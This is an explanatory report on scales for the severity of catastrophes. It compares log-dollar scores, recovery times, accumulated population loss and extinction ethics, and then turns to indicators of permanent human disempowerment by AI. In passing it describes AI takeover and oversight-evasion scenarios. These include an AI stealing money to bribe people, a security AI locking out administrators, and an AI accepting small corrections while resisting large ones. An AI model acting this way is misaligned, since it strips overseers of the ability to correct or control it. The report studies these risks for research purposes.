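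severity = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, divided by 14.74 (the logarithm of 550 trillion) and multiplied by 100, so each tenfold rise in the loss adds 6.8 points. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 9.146 ÷ 14.74 × 100 = 62, and one of $30 billion scores 10.477 ÷ 14.74 × 100 = 71.

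| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money to bribe people | Amount stolen | $3 billion | 64.3 |
| Email assistant makes people anxious | One year of extra US medical costs | $6.32 billion | 66.5 |
| AI causes long blackouts | Value of electricity not supplied | $2.26 trillion | 83.8 |
| AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | Lost world output | $5.5 trillion | 86.4 |
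| Security AI locks out administrators | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89.0 |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | Published estimates for Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89.3 |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | Great Depression, 1929–1932 | $16.7 trillion | 89.7 |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 95.5 |
| Extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth and a price per life | $543.5 trillion | 100.0 |

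For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assume that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. They value each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000–15,000 and take the middle of the resulting range.

They sort the scenarios into three categories. A **deviation** is a small failure that people can easily contain and that costs less than $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, but people can contain it. **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the main example. Eight of the scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation.

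The scores make the scenarios look closer together than they are, because the scale starts at $1 and takes 62 points to reach the national threshold. If it started at $1 billion, the least costly scenario would score 8 instead of 64. Stix and colleagues write that their scenarios range upwards from $30 billion, but their list includes the two at the top of the table, which cost less.

### One estimate on both axes

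The grid's main weakness is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. The blackouts score 83.8 on both axes, and extinction scores 100 on both. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the grid adds no information to the column of scores above.

Their reason is that the scenarios give too little detail about persistence to estimate it separately. They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Cost may well be a rough guide to persistence, but a second axis is useful mainly for showing exceptions, and this method can't show any. It would place a severe but brief attack, such as one that wiped out a country's bank records in an hour and then stopped, on the diagonal. It would also place a nuisance program there if nobody could remove it from the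 world's computers, even though the program would be persistent and not severe.

The email assistant may be an exception of this kind. In the original story, people take years to notice that the software is making them anxious and distrustful. The estimate covers only one year of medical costs. Ten years at the same rate would cost $63 billion and raise the score to 73 on both axes, although the harm in any one year would be no worse.

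### The price of extinction

Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures. The first is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, which they assume would all be lost. The second is $600 trillion, which the American judge Richard Posner calculated in 2004 by valuing each life at $50,000. The average is just under the $550 trillion that marks the top of the scale.

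Neither number is a good measure of how bad extinction would be. World wealth is the price of property, and it would be the same if half as many people owned it. Posner's total equals 12 billion lives at $50,000 each, which is more people than have ever been alive at once. His value per life is also very low. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, 284 times as much. At that value, the war in case C would score 109, well above the mark for extinction.

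The logarithm compresses differences at the top, as it does on Richardson's scale. The pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity scores only 4.5 points less than extinction. The cost estimate for the security AI scenario, a computer failure in one country, runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. That uncertainty spans 8.8 points, about twice the gap between the pandemic and extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge many of the graph's limits. They call it experimental, with arbitrary units and inexact boundaries. Because they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe, the line they draw for it is only illustrative. They warn that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They also say that cost may not be the perfect proxy for severity, and suggest that later researchers could use people's health or wellbeing instead.

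The table applies the formula to the test cases, assuming AI causes each one. It uses the paper's figures for deaths in cases A to D ($50,000 each) and for extinction.

| Case | Cost | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | $200 billion | 76.7 | Bounded |
| B. Epidemic | $1 trillion | 81.4 | Bounded |
| C. War | $41 trillion | 92.4 | Bounded |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | $406 trillion | 99.1 | Bounded |
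| E. Extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100.0 | Strict |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | Not estimated | None | Outside the grid's scope |
| G. Lasting misery | Depends on the economy | Unclear | Strict, if nobody can end it |

The epidemic's score depends heavily on what the estimate includes. Covid-19 killed a broadly similar number of people, but the Covid-like scenario scores 89.3 because its estimate is based on economic losses. Case F has no score because Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain.

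The categories separate D from E more clearly than the scores do, because they take account of whether humanity can recover. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, would not separate the two cases even if they measured it independently. Their definition covers interrupting a harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, but not repairing the damage afterwards. The killing eventually stops in both D and E, and the two cases differ in whether anyone is left to rebuild.

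## Duration, recovery and the loss of future generations

A severity scale can also include how long survivors need to rebuild. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, listed recovery times beside death tolls in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*.

### Kahn's table of postwar states

Kahn's table, headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states", covers the United States after nuclear wars of different sizes.

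| Deaths | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The country then had about 180 million people, so the war in the last row kills almost nine in ten. Kahn wanted readers to see that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reports his opinion that in the early 1950s the public found it hard to distinguish 2 million deaths from 100 million, but could tell them apart by the end of the decade.

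Deaths rise 80-fold from the first row to the last, but multiplying them by recovery time widens the range of severity to 8,000-fold.

The table has no column for how well the survivors live, but below it Kahn asked whether they would envy the dead. He thought not, because most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives even though there would be much more tragedy. The Science Bookstore's *Ueberspectacular Understatement Dept* (2009) ridicules a Dr. Coker, who wrote in 1962 that few analysts believed the survivors would envy the dead and predicted only "a very rough year or two".

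Kahn's recovery times were guesses. His main precedent was the Soviet Union, which lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But the war killed about 14% of the Soviet population, so it is weak evidence for the last two rows. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, also found no historical reason for pessimism about eventual recovery. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, was more cautious and tried to identify levels of attack beyond which a working economy would be unlikely without preparation. If such a level exists, recovery time jumps from decades to never once an attack exceeds it, rather than rising smoothly with deaths.

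OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report for the US Congress, found that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after a nuclear war ended, and that the effects nobody can calculate matter at least as much as those that analysts try to quantify.

### Accumulated loss

We can combine the size of a disaster and its duration by adding up the loss in every later year:

accumulated loss = sum over all years of (level without the disaster − actual level)

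The total loss from a catastrophe is the area on a graph between the path society would have taken and the path it takes. The graph can plot output, wellbeing or population. In the simplest version, population would have stayed at 8.2 billion without the catastrophe and recovers in a straight line. The area is then a triangle, equal to half the deaths multiplied by the years until recovery.

| Case | Recovery in 20 years | Recovery in 200 years |
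|---|---|---|
| C. War (10% killed) | 8.2 billion person-years | 82 billion person-years |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 81 billion person-years | 812 billion person-years |

A war that kills a tenth of humanity and takes 200 years to recover from causes a slightly larger loss of person-years than a disaster that kills 99% and takes 20. The 20-year recovery is impossible in practice, because the population would have to grow by 26% a year. Recovery from case D in 200 years needs growth of 2.3% a year, close to the fastest that the world's population has ever grown. With steady growth at that rate, the loss is about 1,290 billion person-years instead of 812 billion, because most of the regrowth comes late.

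Accumulated loss leaves out much of what the victims lose. If the 820 million people killed in case C had 40 years left on average, they lose 33 billion years of life, four times the 8.2 billion in the table for a 20-year recovery. The table's figure is lower because births after the war offset deaths in it. That may be reasonable for measuring damage to a society, but hardly anyone thinks that a birth makes up for killing someone.

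The result also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If civilisation would have kept growing, and a disaster delays its whole path by 20 years without changing humanity's end date, the loss is the final 20 years of the original path. Civilisation's level in those years could have been far higher or lower than today's.

### When the loss never ends

If the population would otherwise have stayed constant at 8.2 billion, extinction would mean the loss of 8.2 billion person-years every year. The total loss would reach 8.2 trillion person-years after a thousand years and 8.2 quadrillion after a million. It is infinite if the count has no end date and distant years are not discounted.

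The total for any other permanent loss, however small, is also infinite. If a disaster permanently lowered the population by 0.1%, its total loss would exceed that of case D with a 200-year recovery after about 99,000 years. A dark age lasting a million years has a finite total, so this measure ranks it below even a slight permanent decline. The measure also cannot rank extinction above the slight decline, since both totals are infinite.

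Setting an end date makes the totals finite. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) expect the Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. If the limit is a billion years, the loss is 8.2 × 10¹⁸ person-years for extinction and a thousandth of that for the 0.1% decline.

### Equal death tolls with different futures

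Two disasters that kill the same number of people can lead to very different total losses over time. Baum and colleagues describe several paths for survivors, who might keep farming and industry, lose both and regain them, stay in a reduced state, or die out later.

Recovery depends partly on what a catastrophe destroys and where the survivors are. A pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact, while a nuclear war would probably destroy cities in the countries it struck. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself run from 150 to 40,000 people, but survivors have to live close enough together to have children, so thousands of people in scattered bunkers may contribute little to later generations. A group on a small island could last for many generations and still die out in a later disaster, while a group on a continent has room to grow.

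Which path survivors take may depend on farming. Baum and colleagues give reasons why people would be most likely to restart it soon after a disaster. Survivors would still remember how to farm and have high-yielding crops and livestock, which could later die out without human care. But other conditions, such as the health of land damaged by industrial farming, would improve only with time.

If survivors failed to restart farming for thousands of years, they might have to wait for the next warm period. Farming arose in the present one, which began about 10,000 years ago. Warm periods last roughly 15,000 years and recur about every 100,000, so the gap between them is around 85,000 years. If 10 million people lived by hunting and gathering throughout such a gap, the accumulated loss would be about 700 trillion person-years. That is more than 800 times the loss in case D with a 200-year recovery,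 even if both disasters had killed 99% of humanity.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two or the last two. Schubert (2018) points out in *Psychology of Existential Risk* that Parfit predicted most people would choose the first two, but himself believed the difference between the last two was very much greater.

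Parfit's view rests on five premises.

1. Humanity could survive for a very long time. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion.
2. People who survived the 99% war would rebuild, so most of that future would still be possible.
3. The lives in that future would be worth living.
4. It is bad if those lives never happen, even though nobody would exist to miss them.
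5. Lives count equally whenever they take place.

Given these premises, a war that kills 99% of people ends billions of lives and perhaps sets progress back by centuries, while killing the last 1% also prevents every later generation from existing. Parfit also thought that the loss of future science, art and moral progress would make extinction much worse.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom quantified the argument in the paper that contains his 15-cell grid. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each.

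The figure is much larger if people settle space. Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life in the reachable universe, or about 10³² lives. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of experience. Both are bounds on what he thinks is possible, not predictions that people will settle space or that computer minds will be conscious.

Even on the Earth-only count of 10¹⁶ lives, extinction is about 1.2 million times worse than case D, which causes 8.118 billion deaths. With 10³² lives at stake, it is about 10²² times worse.

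Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, any assessment of a disaster like case D depends on the chance that recovery fails. A one-in-a-million chance of failure would add 10 billion expected lives to the loss, more than the disaster itself kills. Case D avoids this only because it is defined as a disaster from which the survivors rebuild.

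### Would survivors recover?

If the future is far more valuable than the present, Parfit's ranking holds when recovery is more likely than not. Let *p* be the chance that survivors of the 99% war regain the future they would have had. The war then destroys a fraction 1 − *p* of that future's expected value, and killing the survivors too would destroy the remaining *p*. The second loss is greater if *p* is more than one half. If *p* is less than one half, the war itself causes most of the harm.

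The evidence favours a figure above one half, at least for 82 million survivors, who would be about 2,000 times as numerous as the highest estimate of a self-sustaining population. The OTA report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available online at Atomic Archive, concludes in its chapter on a large Soviet attack that even a few million people can sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions, if they can organise themselves. Baum and colleagues find it plausible that even a series of catastrophes would rarely kill everyone unless one of them was decisive.

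However, nobody has seen an industrial civilisation collapse worldwide, and survivors would have less accessible phosphorus for fertiliser than their ancestors had. After an AI catastrophe, the AI system that caused it might also still be operating and prevent people from rebuilding. Recovery after a natural disaster gives little evidence about that situation. Sienicki and Sienicki set a modest standard for recovery, requiring enough capacity for a viable future but not a copy of today's institutions.

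### Discounting and the risk of later extinction

Discounting shrinks the gap between cases D and E dramatically. The next table counts lost person-years, with recovery from case D taking 200 years.

| Yearly discount | Loss in D | Loss in E | E divided by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 178 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 |
| 1% | 461 billion | 820 billion | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 760 billion | 8.2 trillion | 11 |
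| None, over a billion years | 812 billion | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million |

(The last ratio is higher than the 1.2 million above because Bostrom assumed a population of only one billion.)

Economists have good reasons to discount money. It can earn interest, and an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Neither reason applies directly to lives. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend if the deaths differ only in their date.

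A better reason for giving the distant future less weight is that humanity may not exist by then. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more full centuries. That risk has the same effect as a discount of 0.22% a year and makes extinction about five times as bad as case D. The Oxford Uehiro Centre published a related model in which eliminating this century's existential risk is worth at most *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. At 20%, the limit is five centuries' worth of value. A higher estimate of the risk therefore makes preventing extinction less valuable in this model, because something else would probably end humanity soon afterwards.

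For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk of extinction would have to be about one in ten million per century. The median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, which is 600,000 times higher. Bostrom's numbers are therefore relevant only if today's danger is a temporary peak. The danger could fall if people learn to control the technologies that threaten them or spread to other planets, but this is an additional assumption, and the size of the gap between D and E depends heavily on it.

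### Would the future be good?

Bostrom argues that future lives could be considerably better than the average life today, which is often spoiled by disease, poverty and injustice. If future lives were neither good nor bad on balance, their absence would not make extinction worse, and if they were bad, their absence would make it less bad. Baum and colleagues note that even humanity's survival and growth could be bad under ethical theories that give extra weight to suffering.

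Moderate doubt about the quality of the future barely affects the comparison. Suppose there is a 60% chance that future lives are good and a 40% chance that they are equally bad. Their expected value is then a fifth of what it would be if they were certain to be good. A fifth of 10¹⁶ is 2 × 10¹⁵, about 250,000 times the death toll in case D. The argument fails only for someone who thinks that bad futures, weighted by likelihood and intensity, matter at least as much as good ones.

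### Does it matter if people never exist?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Someone who never exists can't suffer or miss anything, so many people think nobody is harmed when a possible person is never born. Few couples believe they have a duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. If only people alive at the time of the disaster count, extinction is about 1% worse than case D, and even that difference depends on how much the survivors in case D suffer.

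If everyone on Earth became sterile tomorrow, humanity would end, but a measure that counts early deaths would score the event at zero because nobody would die early. Parfit raised the further problem that our choices affect who is born. A policy that ruins the climate also changes when people meet and have children, so the people who live in 2200 would not have existed without it. If we can harm only people who would otherwise have existed, the policy harms none of them, as long as their lives are worth living.

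Some philosophers avoid both extremes. Baum and colleagues describe theories that value humanity's survival and flourishing but not the number of people alive. On these theories, extinction is much worse than case D, but multiplying a billion people by a billion years doesn't tell us how much worse. Some theories that count only existing people can give the future some weight, because people alive now care about what happens after they die.

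### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

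Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and read that humanity could recover unless everyone died. In the last, they read that a utopia would follow if anybody survived. The table gives the share of participants who judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be greater.

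| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Answers to the basic question confirm Parfit's prediction, since fewer than a quarter of the public in either country agreed with him. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result supports the explanation about victims, because people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility result supports it less well, because the increase was clear in Britain but narrowly missed statistical significance in the United States.

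The basic question didn't say whether the survivors would recover. Someone who expected them to die out could value future generations and still judge the first difference greater. The utopia version guaranteed recovery as well as a long and happy future, so the rise in agreement may partly reflect beliefs about recovery. A version that guaranteed recovery but described an ordinary future would help separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of the utopia.

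The answers from people devoted to reducing existential risk are also hard to interpret. Only 71 took part, mostly through effective altruist newsletters and online groups, where Parfit's argument is well known. They may have joined these communities because they already found extinction uniquely bad, or they may have come to that opinion afterwards.

Agreeing with Parfit also doesn't commit anyone to a ratio of a million. The participants judged which of two differences in badness was greater, which requires an interval scale, but nobody asked them how much greater it was. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. The median American put the chance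 of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. Someone who counted 10¹⁶ future lives in full would make prevention the top priority at a far lower probability.

In another of Coleman and colleagues' experiments, participants first considered the death of everyone in a city of one million people. Doing so lowered the median probability they required from 20% to 9.5%, but made no significant difference when they weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. People's priorities therefore seem to depend only weakly on how much is at stake.

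Surveys show that a severity scale built on Bostrom's numbers would depart sharply from most people's judgements, though they cannot settle whether future people matter. The strongest reason to use such a scale anyway is that agreement with Bostrom's view doubled when participants were just reminded of the long term, so many of the answers given without the reminder were probably not carefully thought through.

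### The break between 99% and 100%

The next table gives the accumulated population loss for the seven test cases, without discounting. Cases A to C recover in 20 years and case D in 200.

| Case | Person-years lost | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| B. Epidemic | 200 million | 8.3 |
| C. War | 8.2 billion | 9.9 |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 812 billion | 11.9 |
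| E. Extinction, counted over a billion years | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 18.9 |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | None | Undefined |
| G. Lasting misery | None | Undefined |

D and E are 0.004 apart on Richardson's scale but seven steps apart on this one. Other outcomes can fall between them. If 99% of humanity died and the survivors went without farming for 85,000 years, the logarithm of the accumulated loss would be 14.8. A longer delay before farming resumed would bring the figure still closer to that for extinction. Accumulated loss therefore forms a continuum, and outcomes near the top differ mainly in recovery time, not deaths.

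Cases F and G score nothing because their populations stay the same, although both losses are permanent. Counting wellbeing-years instead would register only G.

The large gap between D and E comes almost entirely from people who are not yet alive. If they are not counted, the gap shrinks to the 82 million extra deaths. An analyst who values humanity's survival for its own sake can still treat extinction as a separate class of outcome, but has to choose how much worse to rate it, because that cannot be calculated from the number of lives lost.

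## Measuring permanent human disempowerment when few people die

Case F scores zero on every scale of deaths, and it may look like a gain in output because its population is rich. But people have permanently lost their influence over the course of civilisation, and a metric has to measure influence to capture that loss.

### How surveys and forecasts treat it

Researchers often describe outcomes like case F. The news report *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risk from AI") covers a review of 58 works containing 95 detailed scenarios. In 60 of them, AI gradually gains control of the future through one uncontrolled system, several systems acting together, or people handing over authority. The reviewers warn that how often a kind of scenario appears doesn't show how likely it is.

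Few instruments measure permanent human disempowerment separately from other outcomes. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their grid because of its "uncertain nature". It can fall under "authoritarian lock-in" in the Delphi study's rubric, but that anchor also covers permanent rule by a human dictator.

Some surveys combine disempowerment with extinction. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, gives a 10% chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment". That figure could mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of case F, or the reverse. The expected death toll is 738 million in the first version and 82 million in the second.

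Grouping extinction with permanent disempowerment also suggests that they are about equally bad. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes could possibly be as bad as extinction, and points out that an AI that dominates people poses a different threat from one that kills them, so the two dangers need separate analysis.

For its AIRO dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models separately for "the probability of AI-enabled human disempowerment" and for the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The launch post gives percentages only for the deadly catastrophes, so its 6% forecast for 2050 doesn't cover case F. Forecasts of disempowerment will also be harder to score, because no count can show that people have lost their influence the way a census can show that a tenth of humanity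 has died.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the institute, looked for warning signs by having experts build simplified networks of the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and a certain event has a 10% chance of happening first. If the event would raise the expert's estimate to 23% and its absence would lower it to 3%, the question of whether it will happen is informative.

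One of the questions that experts found most informative was whether AI would cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. On the prediction site Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has shown a 34% chance. Even a "yes" would only be a warning sign for case F, because an event before 2030 can't show that people have lost their influence permanently.

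### What the loss consists of

Influence can be defined by comparing what happens when people want different things:

influence = chance of A when most people want A − chance of A when most people want B

If a government adopts policy A 90% of the time when most people want it and 20% of the time when they want B, their influence is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). If it adopts A 90% of the time whatever they want, their influence is zero. People who want A will still usually be satisfied, so a survey of satisfaction doesn't measure influence.

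This definition has two weaknesses. If AI systems shape what people want, hardly anyone may ever want B, and researchers can't observe what would happen if they did. A benevolent AI might also grant every wish but remain able to stop at any time. People would then have an influence of 1 but no way to enforce it.

Severity also depends on which decisions humans lose control over. Losing control over traffic lights is much less serious than losing control over weapons or the training of new AI systems. Counting the decisions lost can mislead, because a few decisions determine who makes the others.

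We also need to know how many people have lost influence. If ten people commanded every AI system, humans would still control civilisation, but nearly everyone would be as powerless as in case F. An average for humanity would hide this widespread loss.

The last component is whether people can regain their influence. A country that loses control of its government for a decade and then recovers it has suffered a temporary loss, even if that loss was complete.

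Loss of purpose is a separate harm from loss of political influence, because people could lose their sense of purpose while still governing themselves, or lose all political influence and still find meaning in their families and hobbies. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. In these scenarios people are safe and comfortable, but AI is better than they are at everything that used to give their lives meaning.

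### Survival, capacity and agency

Sienicki and Sienicki use survival, civilisational capacity and agency to describe a future. Case F lacks only agency. They use "agency" to mean people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. Agency doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every machine.

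| Case | Survival | Capacity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 82 million people | Mostly lost, then rebuilt | Kept or regained |
| E. Extinction | Nobody | None | None |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | Everyone | High | None |
| G. Lasting misery | Everyone | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

Sienicki and Sienicki write agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but only as shorthand. They give no method for calculating it and don't specify how influence is spread among people.

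A description of the present state also can't show whether a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use a second set of quantities, the probabilities of avoiding permanent loss of survival, capacity and agency once a dangerous process has begun. A society with agency of 0.3 and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss of agency has little influence now but will probably keep or regain some. It is in much less danger than a society with agency of 0.8 and a 40% chance, even though the second society is better off today.

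They give three reasons for not merging all this into one severity number. There is no common scale, any conversion requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and two societies in the same state can have very different prospects of recovery.

The probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three permanent losses. Multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding all of them, but that assumes the losses are independent. The chance is 90% if the losses always happen together and 70% if no two of them ever do.

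Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

total existential risk = chance of catastrophe × chance that it is accompanied by permanent loss + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 3%, the total is 5% (10% × 20% + 3%). A forecaster who considered only catastrophes would report 2% and miss the 3% from gradual disempowerment.

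The formula also shows why the chance of avoiding permanent loss in a catastrophe is a poor measure of progress by itself. Suppose 20% of catastrophes would involve permanent loss, and a safety measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing the milder ones. If 40% of the remaining catastrophes involve permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss from catastrophes falls from 2% to 1.6%, even though the chance of avoiding it in a catastrophe drops from 80% to 60%.

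### Gradual Disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of how people could reach case F without a disaster. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. As AI replaces human workers, soldiers and officials, that need disappears.

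Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers may gain political power and lobby for rules that speed up automation. AI-generated content may also weaken people's opposition by changing what they believe and want. People and companies can hand power to AI systems through many decisions that each seem sensible, so no AI system has to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be permanent and count as an existential catastrophe.

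In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts of disempowerment include only feedback that makes the loss worse. People also resist, organise, change their minds and fight over new technology, so a path towards disempowerment may branch or reverse. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

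A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose automation removes 3% of people's remaining influence each year. Without resistance, they have about 5% of their original influence left after a century. If resistance also restores 1% of the lost influence each year, their influence levels off at 25% of the original, where gains equal losses.

But resistance may require influence. Workers can strike effectively only if employers need them, and voters can remove a government only if elections still matter. If resistance weakens in proportion to people's remaining influence, the same 1% is too little to keep that influence from falling towards zero. Resistance would have to be more than three times as strong to prevent this. At six times the strength, influence would settle at 50%.

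Jedlička is right that a trend towards automation doesn't prove that people will lose control, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and it uses historical parallels mainly as illustrations. The more important question is whether people can still resist effectively after AI has replaced them at work and in government.

Jedlička also expects major upheaval before advanced AI arrives, because people act on their expectations. In a bank run, the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. A published index of disempowerment could similarly affect what it measures. A sharp fall in measured human control might provoke a successful campaign to restore it, or persuade people that resistance is hopeless.

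### Testing the indicators

A useful indicator has to distinguish case F from a society that delegates freely but can take power back. An example is a rich country where machines do nearly all the work and officials follow AI advice on most matters, but citizens own the machines and vote every few years on which AI systems to keep. Engineers there regularly switch a system off and run its department without it.

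**Labour's share of income** is the part of national income that goes to workers, now roughly half worldwide. It matters because people whose work is essential can demand something in return. The share can fall sharply even as workers grow richer. If national income rises from 100 to 10,000 and workers' total pay rises from 50 to 200, workers earn four times as much but their share drops from 50% to 2%.

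The share would be close to zero in both the delegating society and case F, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding income from property and government payments doesn't help, because people in case F are rich too. A falling share shows that workers have lost one source of bargaining power, but not whether citizens have kept others.

**The state's dependence on people** includes its need for taxpayers and for people to enforce its orders. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Analysts could measure the share of public revenue that comes from human work, or estimate how many people would have to refuse orders before the police and army stopped functioning.

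This indicator also gives a false alarm in the delegating society, where the government taxes machines and may use them as police. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, so strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its people. But Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and workers, so its example is only limited reassurance about a state that needs none of them. The indicator can also miss disempowerment, since a dictatorship may rely on millions of conscripts who have almost no say.

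**Reversible decisions** come closer to measuring disempowerment. An analyst would list the most important decisions that people have delegated and ask whether those people could overturn each one, how long that would take and what it would cost. The delegating society scores well and Case F scores badly, because only the delegating society's citizens can change course, even if they rarely want to and the people in Case F are content.

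It is hard to measure reliably whether people can still overrule an AI system. A written right to do so means little if nobody understands the system or can manage without it. Drills in which people try to overrule the system provide better evidence, but a capable AI might accept corrections in small matters and resist them in large ones. A 99% success rate would be misleading if the 1% of failures included control of the army.

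Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can then stop it. If these are 90% and 80%, people detect and stop the behaviour 72% of the time. Results for today's systems may not apply to more capable ones.

**Democracy indices** combine judgements about elections, courts, free speech and other rights. They matter because elections let people remove their rulers peacefully. The delegating society would score high, as it should. But case F might also score high if people still held free elections for offices that no longer decided anything.

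A low score isn't specific to AI either, since a human dictator can take influence away from everyone else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a 5% chance that at least five of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast covers one way most people could lose influence, but not whether AI would also escape the rulers' control.

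| Indicator | Delegating society | Case F | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Near zero | Near zero | No |
| State's dependence on people | Low | Low | No |
| Reversible decisions | Most, including the important ones | None of the important ones | Yes, if the tests are realistic |
| Democracy index | High | High or low | Not if elections continue without real power |

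The first two indicators can't show that people have lost their influence, but they are still useful as early warnings because they track conditions that may help people keep it.

### Why nobody can observe permanence

A single recovery would disprove permanence, but no period without one can prove it.

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the loss of control is permanent or that people have a 1% chance of regaining control each year. After a century without recovery, the probability that the loss is permanent rises from 50% to 73%. After five centuries it exceeds 99%. But if the yearly chance of recovery is 0.01%, five centuries without recovery raise the probability only to 51%. We therefore learn much less from waiting if recovery was always likely to be slow.

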